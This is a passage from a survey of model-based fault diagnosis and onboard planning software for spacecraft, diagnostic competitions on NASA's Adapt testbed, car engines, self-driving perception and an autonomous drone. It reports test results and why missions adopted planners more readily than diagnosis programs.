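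In the tests, recorded flight data also revealed an error in the model. It predicted the wrong interaction between the Earth's magnetic field and the magnetic coils that help to turn the satellite. The team replaced the prediction with readings from the onboard magnetometer. This is a sensible correction, but the model now relies on the magnetometer where it used to have an independent estimate. *Demonstrating Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Systems on an Operational Mission*, a paper from the same project, lists the quality of the model as one of the conditions for this kind of diagnosis to work.

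By 2020, Mackey and colleagues were building prototypes for a radio and for the attitude control of Lunar Flashlight, another small spacecraft. Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) also worked on the ground. In *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, they connected MONSID to a simulation of a spacecraft with redundant sensors and actuators, and injected faults into the simulation.

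### The Stennis platform in orbit

NASA's Stennis Space Center has its own software for building autonomous systems, the NASA Platform for Autonomous Systems. ASTRA, the platform's orbital test, flew on LizzieSat-1, a commercial satellite that Sidus Space launched in March 2024. In July 2024, NASA announced that ASTRA had achieved its primary mission.

Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, list two criteria for success, both modest. The payload had to send a telemetry message within 60 days of receiving power and accept one software update in orbit within six months of activation. Version 1.0 met both. It ran on its own processor and only monitored the satellite.

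Version 2.0 adds a power manager with a simplified model of the satellite's electrical system. It forecasts the battery's charge and recommends switching off the least important equipment if the charge will fall too low. A conventional monitor would wait until the charge had reached a limit. In a made-up example, the battery holds 600 watt-hours, the lower limit is 500, and the equipment draws 250 watts while the satellite is in darkness. The charge will reach the limit in 24 minutes. If darkness lasts for another 35 minutes, the equipment may draw only about 171 watts, so the manager has to recommend switching off equipment that draws at least 79 watts.

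The team verified version 2.0 on a ground copy of the flight computer. NASA has since announced an agreement under which ASTRA will monitor and manage the power system for the rest of the satellite's life. As of their 2025 paper, however, Underwood and colleagues had not reported ASTRA commanding the satellite, and it would need the operator's permission to do so.

Its developers call this "thinking" autonomy, in contrast to "brute-force" methods that try to list every circumstance in advance. *Implementing Artificial Thinking Autonomy with Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Kirshner, Figueroa and Underwood, 2025) extends the idea to an architecture with separate systems for will, reason and intellect, based on Kant, Hegel and Schopenhauer. The paper consists of design diagrams, and a working implementation was beyond its scope. The flight evidence supports only the claim that the platform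 can run and accept updates in orbit.

### Other diagnosis programs

In Europe, Djebko, Puppe and Kayal developed a diagnosis system at the University of Würzburg and applied it to SONATE, a nanosatellite about the size of three small cubes (*Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Spacecraft*, 2019). This application does not by itself show that the system was tested in flight. All reported tests of the European framework that uses a single model for planning and diagnosis took place on the ground.

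The American company Stottler Henke says its model-based software detected and diagnosed faults in the power system of a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, during an 18-month experiment on the International Space Station that began in February 2022. If the faults were real rather than deliberately injected, this would be the most direct evidence so far of such software working in space. But the company sells the software, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

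A NASA study went further in combining diagnosis with planning, but only in simulation. Frank's *An Intelligent Agent for Autonomous Lunar Exploration* describes an imaginary lander that hops across the Moon by restarting its engine. Ordinary flight software flies the vehicle, while a separate layer contains the planner, the executive and HyDE, a diagnosis program from the same NASA centre as Livingstone. The executive sends a regular "heartbeat" message to a simple monitor, which can restart the executive if the messages stop. This would guard against the kind of failure that ended the Remote Agent's first run, provided that the heartbeat stops whenever the executive's real work stops.

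HyDE could identify the faulty valve or sensor in the simulated propulsion system, but the executive's only response to a hardware fault was to cancel planning or prevent takeoff. A simple alarm would have led to the same decision, although the diagnosis could still help engineers on the ground.

### Planners that went into service

Planning software has progressed further than diagnostic software. On EO-1, ASE's planner, CASPER, chose and scheduled activities in orbit, while other parts of ASE searched the images for interesting events and carried out the commands. But according to Freed and colleagues, NASA allowed ASE on board only after the satellite had completed its planned mission. One ASE run stopped because a file disappeared from memory while CASPER was using it, and the recorder's processor then needed a full restart.

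Perseverance's Onboard Planner has a more important role, because a working Mars rover depends on its schedules. The planner can revise those schedules without knowing which valve or switch has failed.

In December 2025, JPL also used a generative AI model to choose waypoints for two of the rover's drives. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a simulated copy of the rover before sending them to Mars. This check resembles the gatekeeper in the proposals for guaranteed safe AI, although a simulated drive provides much weaker assurance than a proof.

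### From 64 rules to state machines

Most missions kept using fault rules. *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) traces their history at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which builds spacecraft for NASA. On APL's ACE solar observatory, launched in 1997, each rule compared one reading with one or two fixed values. If the reading met the rule's condition for a set number of checks, the rule issued a command or started a list of commands.

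| Spacecraft | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| ACE | 64 |
| NEAR | 165 |
| TIMED | 256 |
| CONTOUR | 259 |
| MESSENGER | 208 |
| New Horizons | 126 |
| STEREO | 156 |

The later drop in the number of rules is misleading, because from MESSENGER onwards a rule could contain any formula and engineers put more into each one. CONTOUR's rules used an average of 2.4 readings or values each, about 620 in total, while MESSENGER's used an average of 10.2, about 2,120 in total. Cancro concludes that MESSENGER was roughly 3.5 times as complex, despite having 51 fewer rules.

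Designers also let rules switch other rules on and off, and used some rules for routine operations that had nothing to do with faults. Each addition solved a problem, but together they made the system harder to review and test. Every spacecraft needed some of the same protection, such as monitoring the health of its components, yet APL did not reuse the rules from one mission on the next. APL had relied on rules for a decade, and its criticism of them was much the same as the one advocates of models had made.

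APL responded with a successor system, ExecSpec, which replaces the rules with state machines rather than model-based diagnosis. Engineers draw the state machines as diagrams and upload them to the spacecraft. They still decide the response to each fault, but they can read the whole design, copy standard parts from a library, and check the design with the model checker NuSMV. Human testers had needed about 14 staff-hours per requirement for STEREO. In an early trial on an ExecSpec model of STEREO's autonomy system, NuSMV checked up to one requirement per second, not counting the time needed to build the model and write the requirements. Cancro cautions that model checking becomes impractical for large models and can't replace tests on real hardware.

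ExecSpec gives engineers one of the benefits of formal models, a design that a machine can check, without requiring them to rely on software that works out its own responses in flight. This may be the better choice for many missions.

### Why so few missions adopted diagnosis from models

Kurien and R-Moreno (2010), in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, state that no spacecraft project adopted Livingstone in operations or flew it again after the two experiments. To their knowledge, no project had adopted any other model-based diagnosis program in operations either. Both had worked on the Livingstone flights and had reason to want a different result. Their earlier paper, *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008), argued that a program can work as promised and still not be worth its cost to a mission.

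They propose looking back at a completed mission and asking how much a perfect diagnosis and recovery system would have gained. Suppose that a three-year mission enters safe mode ten times and loses three days each time while operators find the problem. (These numbers are only an illustration.) A perfect system would save at most 30 days, or under 3 per cent of the mission. A real one saves time only if all of the following happen:

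> days saved = days lost × P(the model covers the fault) × P(the diagnosis is correct) × P(the spacecraft can recover by itself)

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the saving drops to about 7 days. The mission also has to pay for the model and its tests, and any false alarms would use up some of the time saved. Kurien and R-Moreno applied their method to the Mars Exploration Rovers and used it to identify which of their original assumptions had been wrong. During the 143 days of extended running on EO-1, no fault occurred within the model's scope, so even perfect diagnosis would have saved nothing.

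The case for model-based reasoning is stronger when one fault could end the mission before operators can respond, as on Mars Polar Lander. A small chance of saving the spacecraft can be worth more than a week of observations. But mission managers are also least willing to try new software at such moments.

Freed and colleagues, who worked at NASA and the company TRACLabs, explain this reluctance. Intelligent control software makes decisions that are hard to inspect. It often starts either as a research product, written partly to support publications, or as software built for a single mission, which is then its first real use. A long record of use is the best source of trust, but software can't build up that record if no mission will accept it.

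It is also unclear who should write the model, because the researchers don't know the spacecraft and its engineers don't know the modelling language. For the Remote Agent, the researchers wrote the models with help from the engineers and had to revise them many times. Freed and colleagues would prefer programs that can read the diagrams engineers already draw.

On the ground, engineers' trust in autonomous software grew with use at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planner and executive called 3T controlled an experimental water recycling system with about 200 sensors and actuators. At first, the engineers insisted on having someone present overnight, but they dropped this requirement after three months. Over the whole test, the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours. It helped that the engineers could take over any pump or valve themselves. When they needed to flush some tubes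 by hand, for example, the 3T team added a switch that suspended one automatic shutdown for 20 minutes.

Freed and colleagues suggest that spacecraft could follow a similar path. A mission might first let the software adjust the timing of commands, then their order, then the method for reaching a goal, and only later the choice of goals. This seems more realistic than asking a manager to hand over the whole spacecraft at once. It suits planners better than diagnosis programs, though, because a planner is used every day, while a diagnosis program may run for years before a fault occurs.

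### The advocates' reply

Mackey and colleagues argue that conventional fault protection is designed to make a spacecraft safe rather than keep it working, and that it responds poorly to faults nobody anticipated. An onboard planner loses much of its value if the spacecraft stops and waits for Earth whenever something goes wrong. They also note that a model can provide positive evidence that a component is working or that a repair has succeeded. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that nobody wrote the right rule. A final ground demonstration supported their case: MONSID, MEXEC and a navigation program together kept calculating a simulated ASTERIA's orbit despite injected faults.

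This reply is strongest for spacecraft that have spare parts to switch to and can't wait for instructions. EO-1's team did not demonstrate recovery, partly because the spacecraft had few backups. Perseverance is a partial counterexample, because its planner is useful without any component-level diagnosis. The advocates still need an example of a mission on which knowing the exact fault changes what the spacecraft does next.

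### The position in 2026

Planners now have authority over working spacecraft, whereas diagnosis from component models remains largely experimental.

| Software | Task | Most advanced use | Commanded a spacecraft there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livingstone 2 | diagnosis | in orbit on EO-1, 2004–2005 | no |
| MONSID | diagnosis | ground tests and simulations, up to 2025 | no |
| ASTRA 1.0 | monitoring | in orbit on LizzieSat-1, from 2024 | no |
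| ASTRA 2.0 | power management | ground copy of the flight computer, by 2025 | no |
| ASE | planning and execution | in orbit on EO-1, after its main mission | yes |
| MEXEC | planning and execution | in orbit on ASTERIA, 2019 | yes |
| Onboard Planner | scheduling | on Mars with Perseverance, since 2023 | yes |

The difference is probably because a poor schedule usually wastes some observing time, while a wrong diagnosis could lead a spacecraft to shut down a healthy engine. Mackey and colleagues have suggested a cheaper next step, in which a program like MONSID would analyse a mission's data on the ground or run on board in "shadow mode", without controlling anything. Operators could then compare its diagnoses of real faults with their own.

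## Cars, aircraft, power systems and underwater vehicles

NASA's Ames Research Center built Adapt to compare programs that diagnose faults. It is an electrical power system like those in spacecraft and aircraft, with batteries, relays, circuit breakers, pumps, fans and lights. Because Adapt is on the ground, researchers can repeat a fault as often as they like and score each program's answer, which they couldn't do on a spacecraft in flight.

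### The first diagnostic competition

Adapt was the main benchmark in the competition that Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues (2009) describe in *First International Diagnosis Competition*. Twelve programs took part, some in more than one test. Nine diagnosed a small version of Adapt with 37 components, six diagnosed the full version with 173, and three diagnosed a set of standard digital circuits. The organisers caused some of Adapt's faults by hand, for example by tripping a circuit breaker, and others in software, by blocking commands or altering sensor readings.

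The table gives the results for the full system. There were 120 runs of about four minutes each, 40 of them without a fault and the rest with up to three. A diagnosis error is a component whose mode the program got wrong, so blaming the wrong component counts twice, once for the component blamed and once for the one overlooked. The final score also covers speed and memory. (The counts of false alarms and missed faults follow from the published rates.)

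| Program | Method | False alarms | Missed faults | Diagnosis errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProADAPT | Bayesian network | 3 | 11 | 76 | 83.2 |
| StanfordDA | optimisation with a circuit model | 14 | 4 | 111 | 81.5 |
| RODON | conflicts, with fault modes | 26 | 7 | 84 | 70.5 |
| HyDE | conflicts | 0 | 24 | 122 | 61.0 |
| Fault Buster | statistics and a neural network | 57 | 12 | 130 | 52.4 |
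| Wizards of Oz | consistency with the model | 24 | 7 | 159 | 51.4 |

The organisers injected 130 faults, so a program that never reported anything would have made 130 diagnosis errors. Wizards of Oz made more than 130, and even ProADAPT made more than 65. Fault Buster's total was exactly 130 because its diagnoses used names that were not in the competition's catalogue, and the organisers treated them as empty. Fault Buster was the only entry with a neural network, so the competition provides little evidence about how well learned programs identify faults.

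The organisers classed ProADAPT as probabilistic, not model-based, but its knowledge is also a model of the machine. *The ProADAPT System in the 2009 Diagnostic Challenge Competition* (Ricks and Mengshoel, 2009) describes its Bayesian networks, which use probabilities to represent how the states of components affect each other and the sensors. Ricks and Mengshoel compiled the networks into arithmetic formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly. They claim an accuracy of over 96 per cent. In 97 per cent of competition runs on the small system and 88 per cent on the full one, ProADAPT correctly judged whether there was a fault.

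ProADAPT had the highest score on both versions of Adapt, but RODON was the official winner because the teams behind ProADAPT and StanfordDA had received funding to work on the testbed. RODON came last of three in the circuit test and returned no diagnoses for the four largest circuits, but it was again the official winner because the developers of the other two programs had helped to design the competition.

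### False alarms and simple alarms

A second paper by many of the same researchers, *Benchmarking Diagnostic Algorithms on an Electrical Power System Testbed*, examines individual mistakes. In one fault-free run on the small system, a current sensor's reading briefly spiked, and seven of the nine programs raised a false alarm. The other two, Wizards of Oz and HyDE-A (a version of HyDE), waited for readings to settle before diagnosing anything. They raised no false alarms on the small system, but they missed about half of its 32 faults and took more than 11 seconds on average to detect the others.

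Another engineer built a second version, HyDE-S, on the same reasoning program but without the long wait. It missed only two faults and took 0.13 seconds on average to detect the rest, but it raised seven false alarms. The engineer's choice of waiting time affected the results at least as much as the method of reasoning did.

Timing also caused false alarms on the full system. In one run, the computer commanded a relay to open, and 51 milliseconds later the relay's sensor still read "closed". The next reading, half a second later, was "open". This delay is normal for the relay, but a program that modelled the change as immediate would report a fault. Livingstone 2 raised similar false alarms on Earth Observing One.

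Only ProADAPT detected when a voltage sensor froze at a value within its normal range. It could also usually distinguish a frozen sensor from one whose readings had shifted, because a frozen reading has no noise. A model that sorts readings into "low", "normal" and "high" discards the noise before the reasoning starts.

RacerX, a very simple program, did well at detecting faults on the small system. It raised an alarm whenever a sensor reading changed by more than a set percentage, and it was wrong on only 7 of 62 runs. Only ProADAPT and RODON did better. But relays changed position during those runs only because of faults, so every lasting change in the readings was a symptom. On the full system, ordinary commands would also have triggered its alarm. RacerX also couldn't identify which component had failed.

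The final scores should be read with some caution, because points depended on a program's rank in each category rather than on how well it had done. A program called RulesRule had an error in its rules and raised false alarms in 47 of the 62 runs. It made 76 diagnosis errors, while a program that reported nothing would have made 32. It still finished fifth of nine because it was fast, used little memory and never missed a fault.

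For the 2010 competition, the organisers changed the scoring to judge how well each of the seven programs' diagnoses served particular uses (*Second International Diagnostics Competition*). In the 2011 results, two of the three programs, QED and Antigen, detected faults with the same accuracy, 98.7 per cent, but Antigen's mistakes gave it a cost of 350, compared with 50 for QED (NASA, 2011).

### How SAFARI trades completeness for speed

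The circuit test included SAFARI, which competed under the name Lydia. Feldman, Provan and van Gemund describe it in *Computing Multiple Minimal Diagnoses*. SAFARI starts from a random set of faulty components that is consistent with the observations, rather than looking for conflicts as most of the methods described so far do. It then tries to clear components one at a time, like the earlier method for finding a single minimal diagnosis, but in random order. After a fixed number of consecutive failures, it stores the remaining set as a diagnosis and starts again from a new guess. It discards any stored set that contains a smaller one.

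In one example, a subtraction circuit has seven gates, and the first consistent guess is that gates 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 are faulty. SAFARI clears gate 7, then gates 2 and 5, leaving a double fault in gates 1 and 4.

The random order favours small diagnoses. Suppose a machine has only two minimal diagnoses, a fault in A and a double fault in B and C, and the search starts with every component marked faulty. If it clears B or C before A, it can no longer clear A, and it ends with A alone. It finds the double fault only if it clears A before both B and C, which happens one time in three. Feldman and colleagues argue that, in general, the chance of finding a particular diagnosis falls exponentially with the number of faults in it.

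SAFARI cannot determine whether it has found every diagnosis, or even the smallest. In tests with many restarts, it found between 78.5 and 100 per cent of the smallest diagnoses, depending on the circuit. For some observations it found none of them, in up to 13 per cent of cases on the worst circuit. This happened mainly when exactly one component could explain the symptoms on its own. A complete search would help a technician most in these cases, because it would identify the one part to replace.

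For the competition, Feldman and colleagues also switched off the full consistency check and relied on unit propagation, the fast but incomplete method that Livingstone used. They estimate that fewer than 20 per cent of the resulting diagnoses were impossible, and they accepted these errors because the change improved the scores overall.

The competition rated diagnoses by their utility, which was higher when a technician would replace fewer parts needlessly. SAFARI took 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 17.9 seconds for NGDE, a newer version of the General Diagnostic Engine, and used about a tenth of the memory. But its average utility was lower, at 0.097 to NGDE's 0.126. Both utilities are low, mainly because many different sets of faulty gates produce the same outputs.

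On the ten circuits that both RODON and NGDE could diagnose, RODON averaged 17.8 seconds and NGDE 13.7. RODON's overall average of 12.7 seconds is lower than NGDE's, but it counts the four circuits that RODON failed to diagnose as taking no time.

### Car engines and learned fault detectors

Emissions rules already require cars to monitor their own engines. Much of this monitoring consists of separate checks that store a trouble code for a mechanic. In the late 1990s, European carmakers and universities tried model-based diagnosis in demonstration cars through the Vehicle Model-Based Diagnosis project. Researchers working with Fiat ran the slow reasoning in advance, on a model of a diesel injection system, and turned the results into a decision tree small enough for the car's computer, which would not need to run the reasoning program itself.

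More recent work combines models with learning. Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025), in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data*, set a problem based on a Volvo petrol engine on a test bench. The task is to diagnose the engine's air path, which can have a leak in the intake manifold or a fault in one of three sensors. Competitors received 94 equations describing the air flow, but not the values of their constants. They also received recordings of one fault-free drive and seven drives with faults.

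The recordings had deliberate gaps. For example, they included an intake pressure sensor that read too low but not one that read too high, although the final test covered both. A program that only learned to recognise the recorded faults could therefore fail on an unrecorded fault of the same type. Six teams submitted solutions in 2024. One team, from Warsaw, used only fault-free data to train models that predict individual signals from the others. Its program compares 13 such predictions with the actual readings and uses the differences to detect and classify faults.

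The same engine was one of three benchmarks when the diagnostic competition returned in 2025 after a long break. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the winning program for the engine benchmark in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. To detect faults, a neural network learns from two fault-free drives to compress and reconstruct the engine's signals. If the network reconstructs new readings badly, the program treats them as suspicious. It reports a fault once 80 per cent of the readings in the last seven seconds are suspicious.

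The program uses the engine's equations to identify the fault. The team looked for small sets of equations with one more equation than unknowns. The extra equation provides a check on the readings, and each failed check is a conflict among the parts involved. In theory, four such checks are enough to distinguish the four faults. A leak in the intake manifold, for instance, should cause only two of the checks to fail. Because the constants were missing, the team trained a small neural network for each check to predict one signal from the others. The readings were too noisy to rely on a simple pattern of passes and failures, so a final network converts the four prediction errors into probabilities.

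| Test | Faults detected | False alarms | Average probability given to the correct fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied recordings | 87% | 0% | 73.8% |
| New driving cycle | 100% | many | 66.2% |

The 100 per cent detection rate on the new driving cycle is weak evidence of the program's ability, because a program that always raised an alarm would achieve the same rate. The learned detector had treated an unfamiliar way of driving as a fault. The identification step, which the equations had shaped, lost much less accuracy. This suggests that even an incomplete model helps a learned program handle new conditions, though one engine and four faults are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The results on the supplied recordings also overstate the program's accuracy, because the team had used most of those recordings to train or tune it.

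### Self-driving cars that misjudge the road

A self-driving car can misjudge its surroundings even when nothing in it is broken, for example if a neural network overlooks a pedestrian. Engineers can't describe every way such a network might fail, but they can check whether its output agrees with that of other parts of the system. Antonante, Carlone and colleagues at MIT used such disagreements to detect faults, and tested their method in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software.

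Suppose the camera and radar software both report an obstacle 20 metres ahead, but the software for the lidar, a laser scanner, reports a clear road. The lidar report conflicts with each of the other two, so the two minimal diagnoses are that the lidar software is wrong or that the camera and radar software are both wrong.

A single fault is usually more likely, so the program would suspect the lidar. But that assumes the camera and the radar fail independently. If both had mistaken a metal sign above the road for an obstacle, the single-fault diagnosis would be wrong. And if all three sensors overlooked the same pedestrian, the program would have no conflict to detect.

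### An aircraft that searches for a safe plan

Popular autopilots for small uncrewed aircraft respond to a failure with a fixed action, such as flying home or landing immediately. NASA's Decision Maker instead searches for a plan that suits the fault and the surroundings. Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues describe it in *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*. Engineers model how faults spread between components, which functions each fault affects and how it limits the flight. An aircraft with a weak battery, for example, must avoid steep climbs.

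The program tries possible actions in a fixed order, from the least to the most disruptive:

1. Continue the flight plan.
2. Carry out a test to identify the fault.
3. Switch to a backup component.
4. Skip part of the route.
5. Divert to an emergency landing site.
6. Land at the nearest safe point.
7. Release the parachute.

For each action, the system predicts the aircraft's position, battery charge and remaining abilities, then plans the rest of the flight from that predicted state. If the plan breaks a safety limit, it goes back and tries the next action. Unlike Burton, it can command an action just to gain information.

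NASA tested the program on an octocopter, a drone with eight rotors, that was surveying a field at a height of about 4 metres. Two minutes into the flight, the ground station injected a fault into the lidar altimeter. The altitude readings no longer agreed, which could have meant a fault in the lidar, the barometer or the satellite navigation. The Decision Maker ordered a climb of 4 metres. The lidar's reading stayed constant during the climb, which showed that the lidar was faulty.

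The survey needed precise heights, the drone had no spare lidar and the mission allowed no shortcuts, so the program searched for a landing site. To reach the first, the drone had to cross a fence, which required the lidar. All routes to the second passed through airspace reserved for other drones. The program found a longer but permitted route to the third, and the drone flew there. A fixed rule to fly home would not have accounted for the fence or the reserved airspace.

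The flight demonstrated every step from the first symptom to a safe destination, which neither Livingstone 2 nor MONSID has done in orbit. However, it was a single flight, the team had chosen the fault, and a human pilot handled the take-off and landing. Schumann and colleagues note that the test did not use most of the program's advanced features. They regard the program as safety-critical and left its verification and possible certification to future work.

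### Fleets, drivers and mechanics

As with spacecraft, engineers know the components of all these machines and how they connect. But some have many sensors. Adapt has more than a hundred, according to NASA, whereas the car engine benchmark provides eight sensor signals and two control signals.

There are also far more cars than spacecraft. If a fault affects one car in 10,000 each year, a fleet of a million cars will produce about 100 cases a year, while a single spacecraft would probably never have it. In principle, a program could learn from those cases, and engineers could estimate the fault's probability instead of guessing it. But a recording is useful for this only if somebody has confirmed the cause, and a workshop that replaces several parts at once may not find out which one was faulty. Jung and colleagues point out that deliberate experiments with faults are costly and sometimes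 impossible, so even engine developers have only a few examples of each fault.

When a car develops a fault, people can also do much of the diagnosis and repair. The driver can stop at the roadside, and a mechanic can take further measurements or try a new part. An onboard program that narrows the fault down to three components may therefore be good enough for a car, while one on a spacecraft might have to identify which component has failed before the spacecraft can respond.

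Underwater vehicles are closer to spacecraft, because radio barely penetrates seawater and a submerged vehicle often has to deal with a fault by itself. British researchers have applied Livingstone 2 to Autosub 6000, an uncrewed vehicle that explores the deep ocean. Unlike a spacecraft, it can usually drop a weight and float to the surface, where a ship can recover it. Engineers can then open it up and check whether the diagnosis was right.
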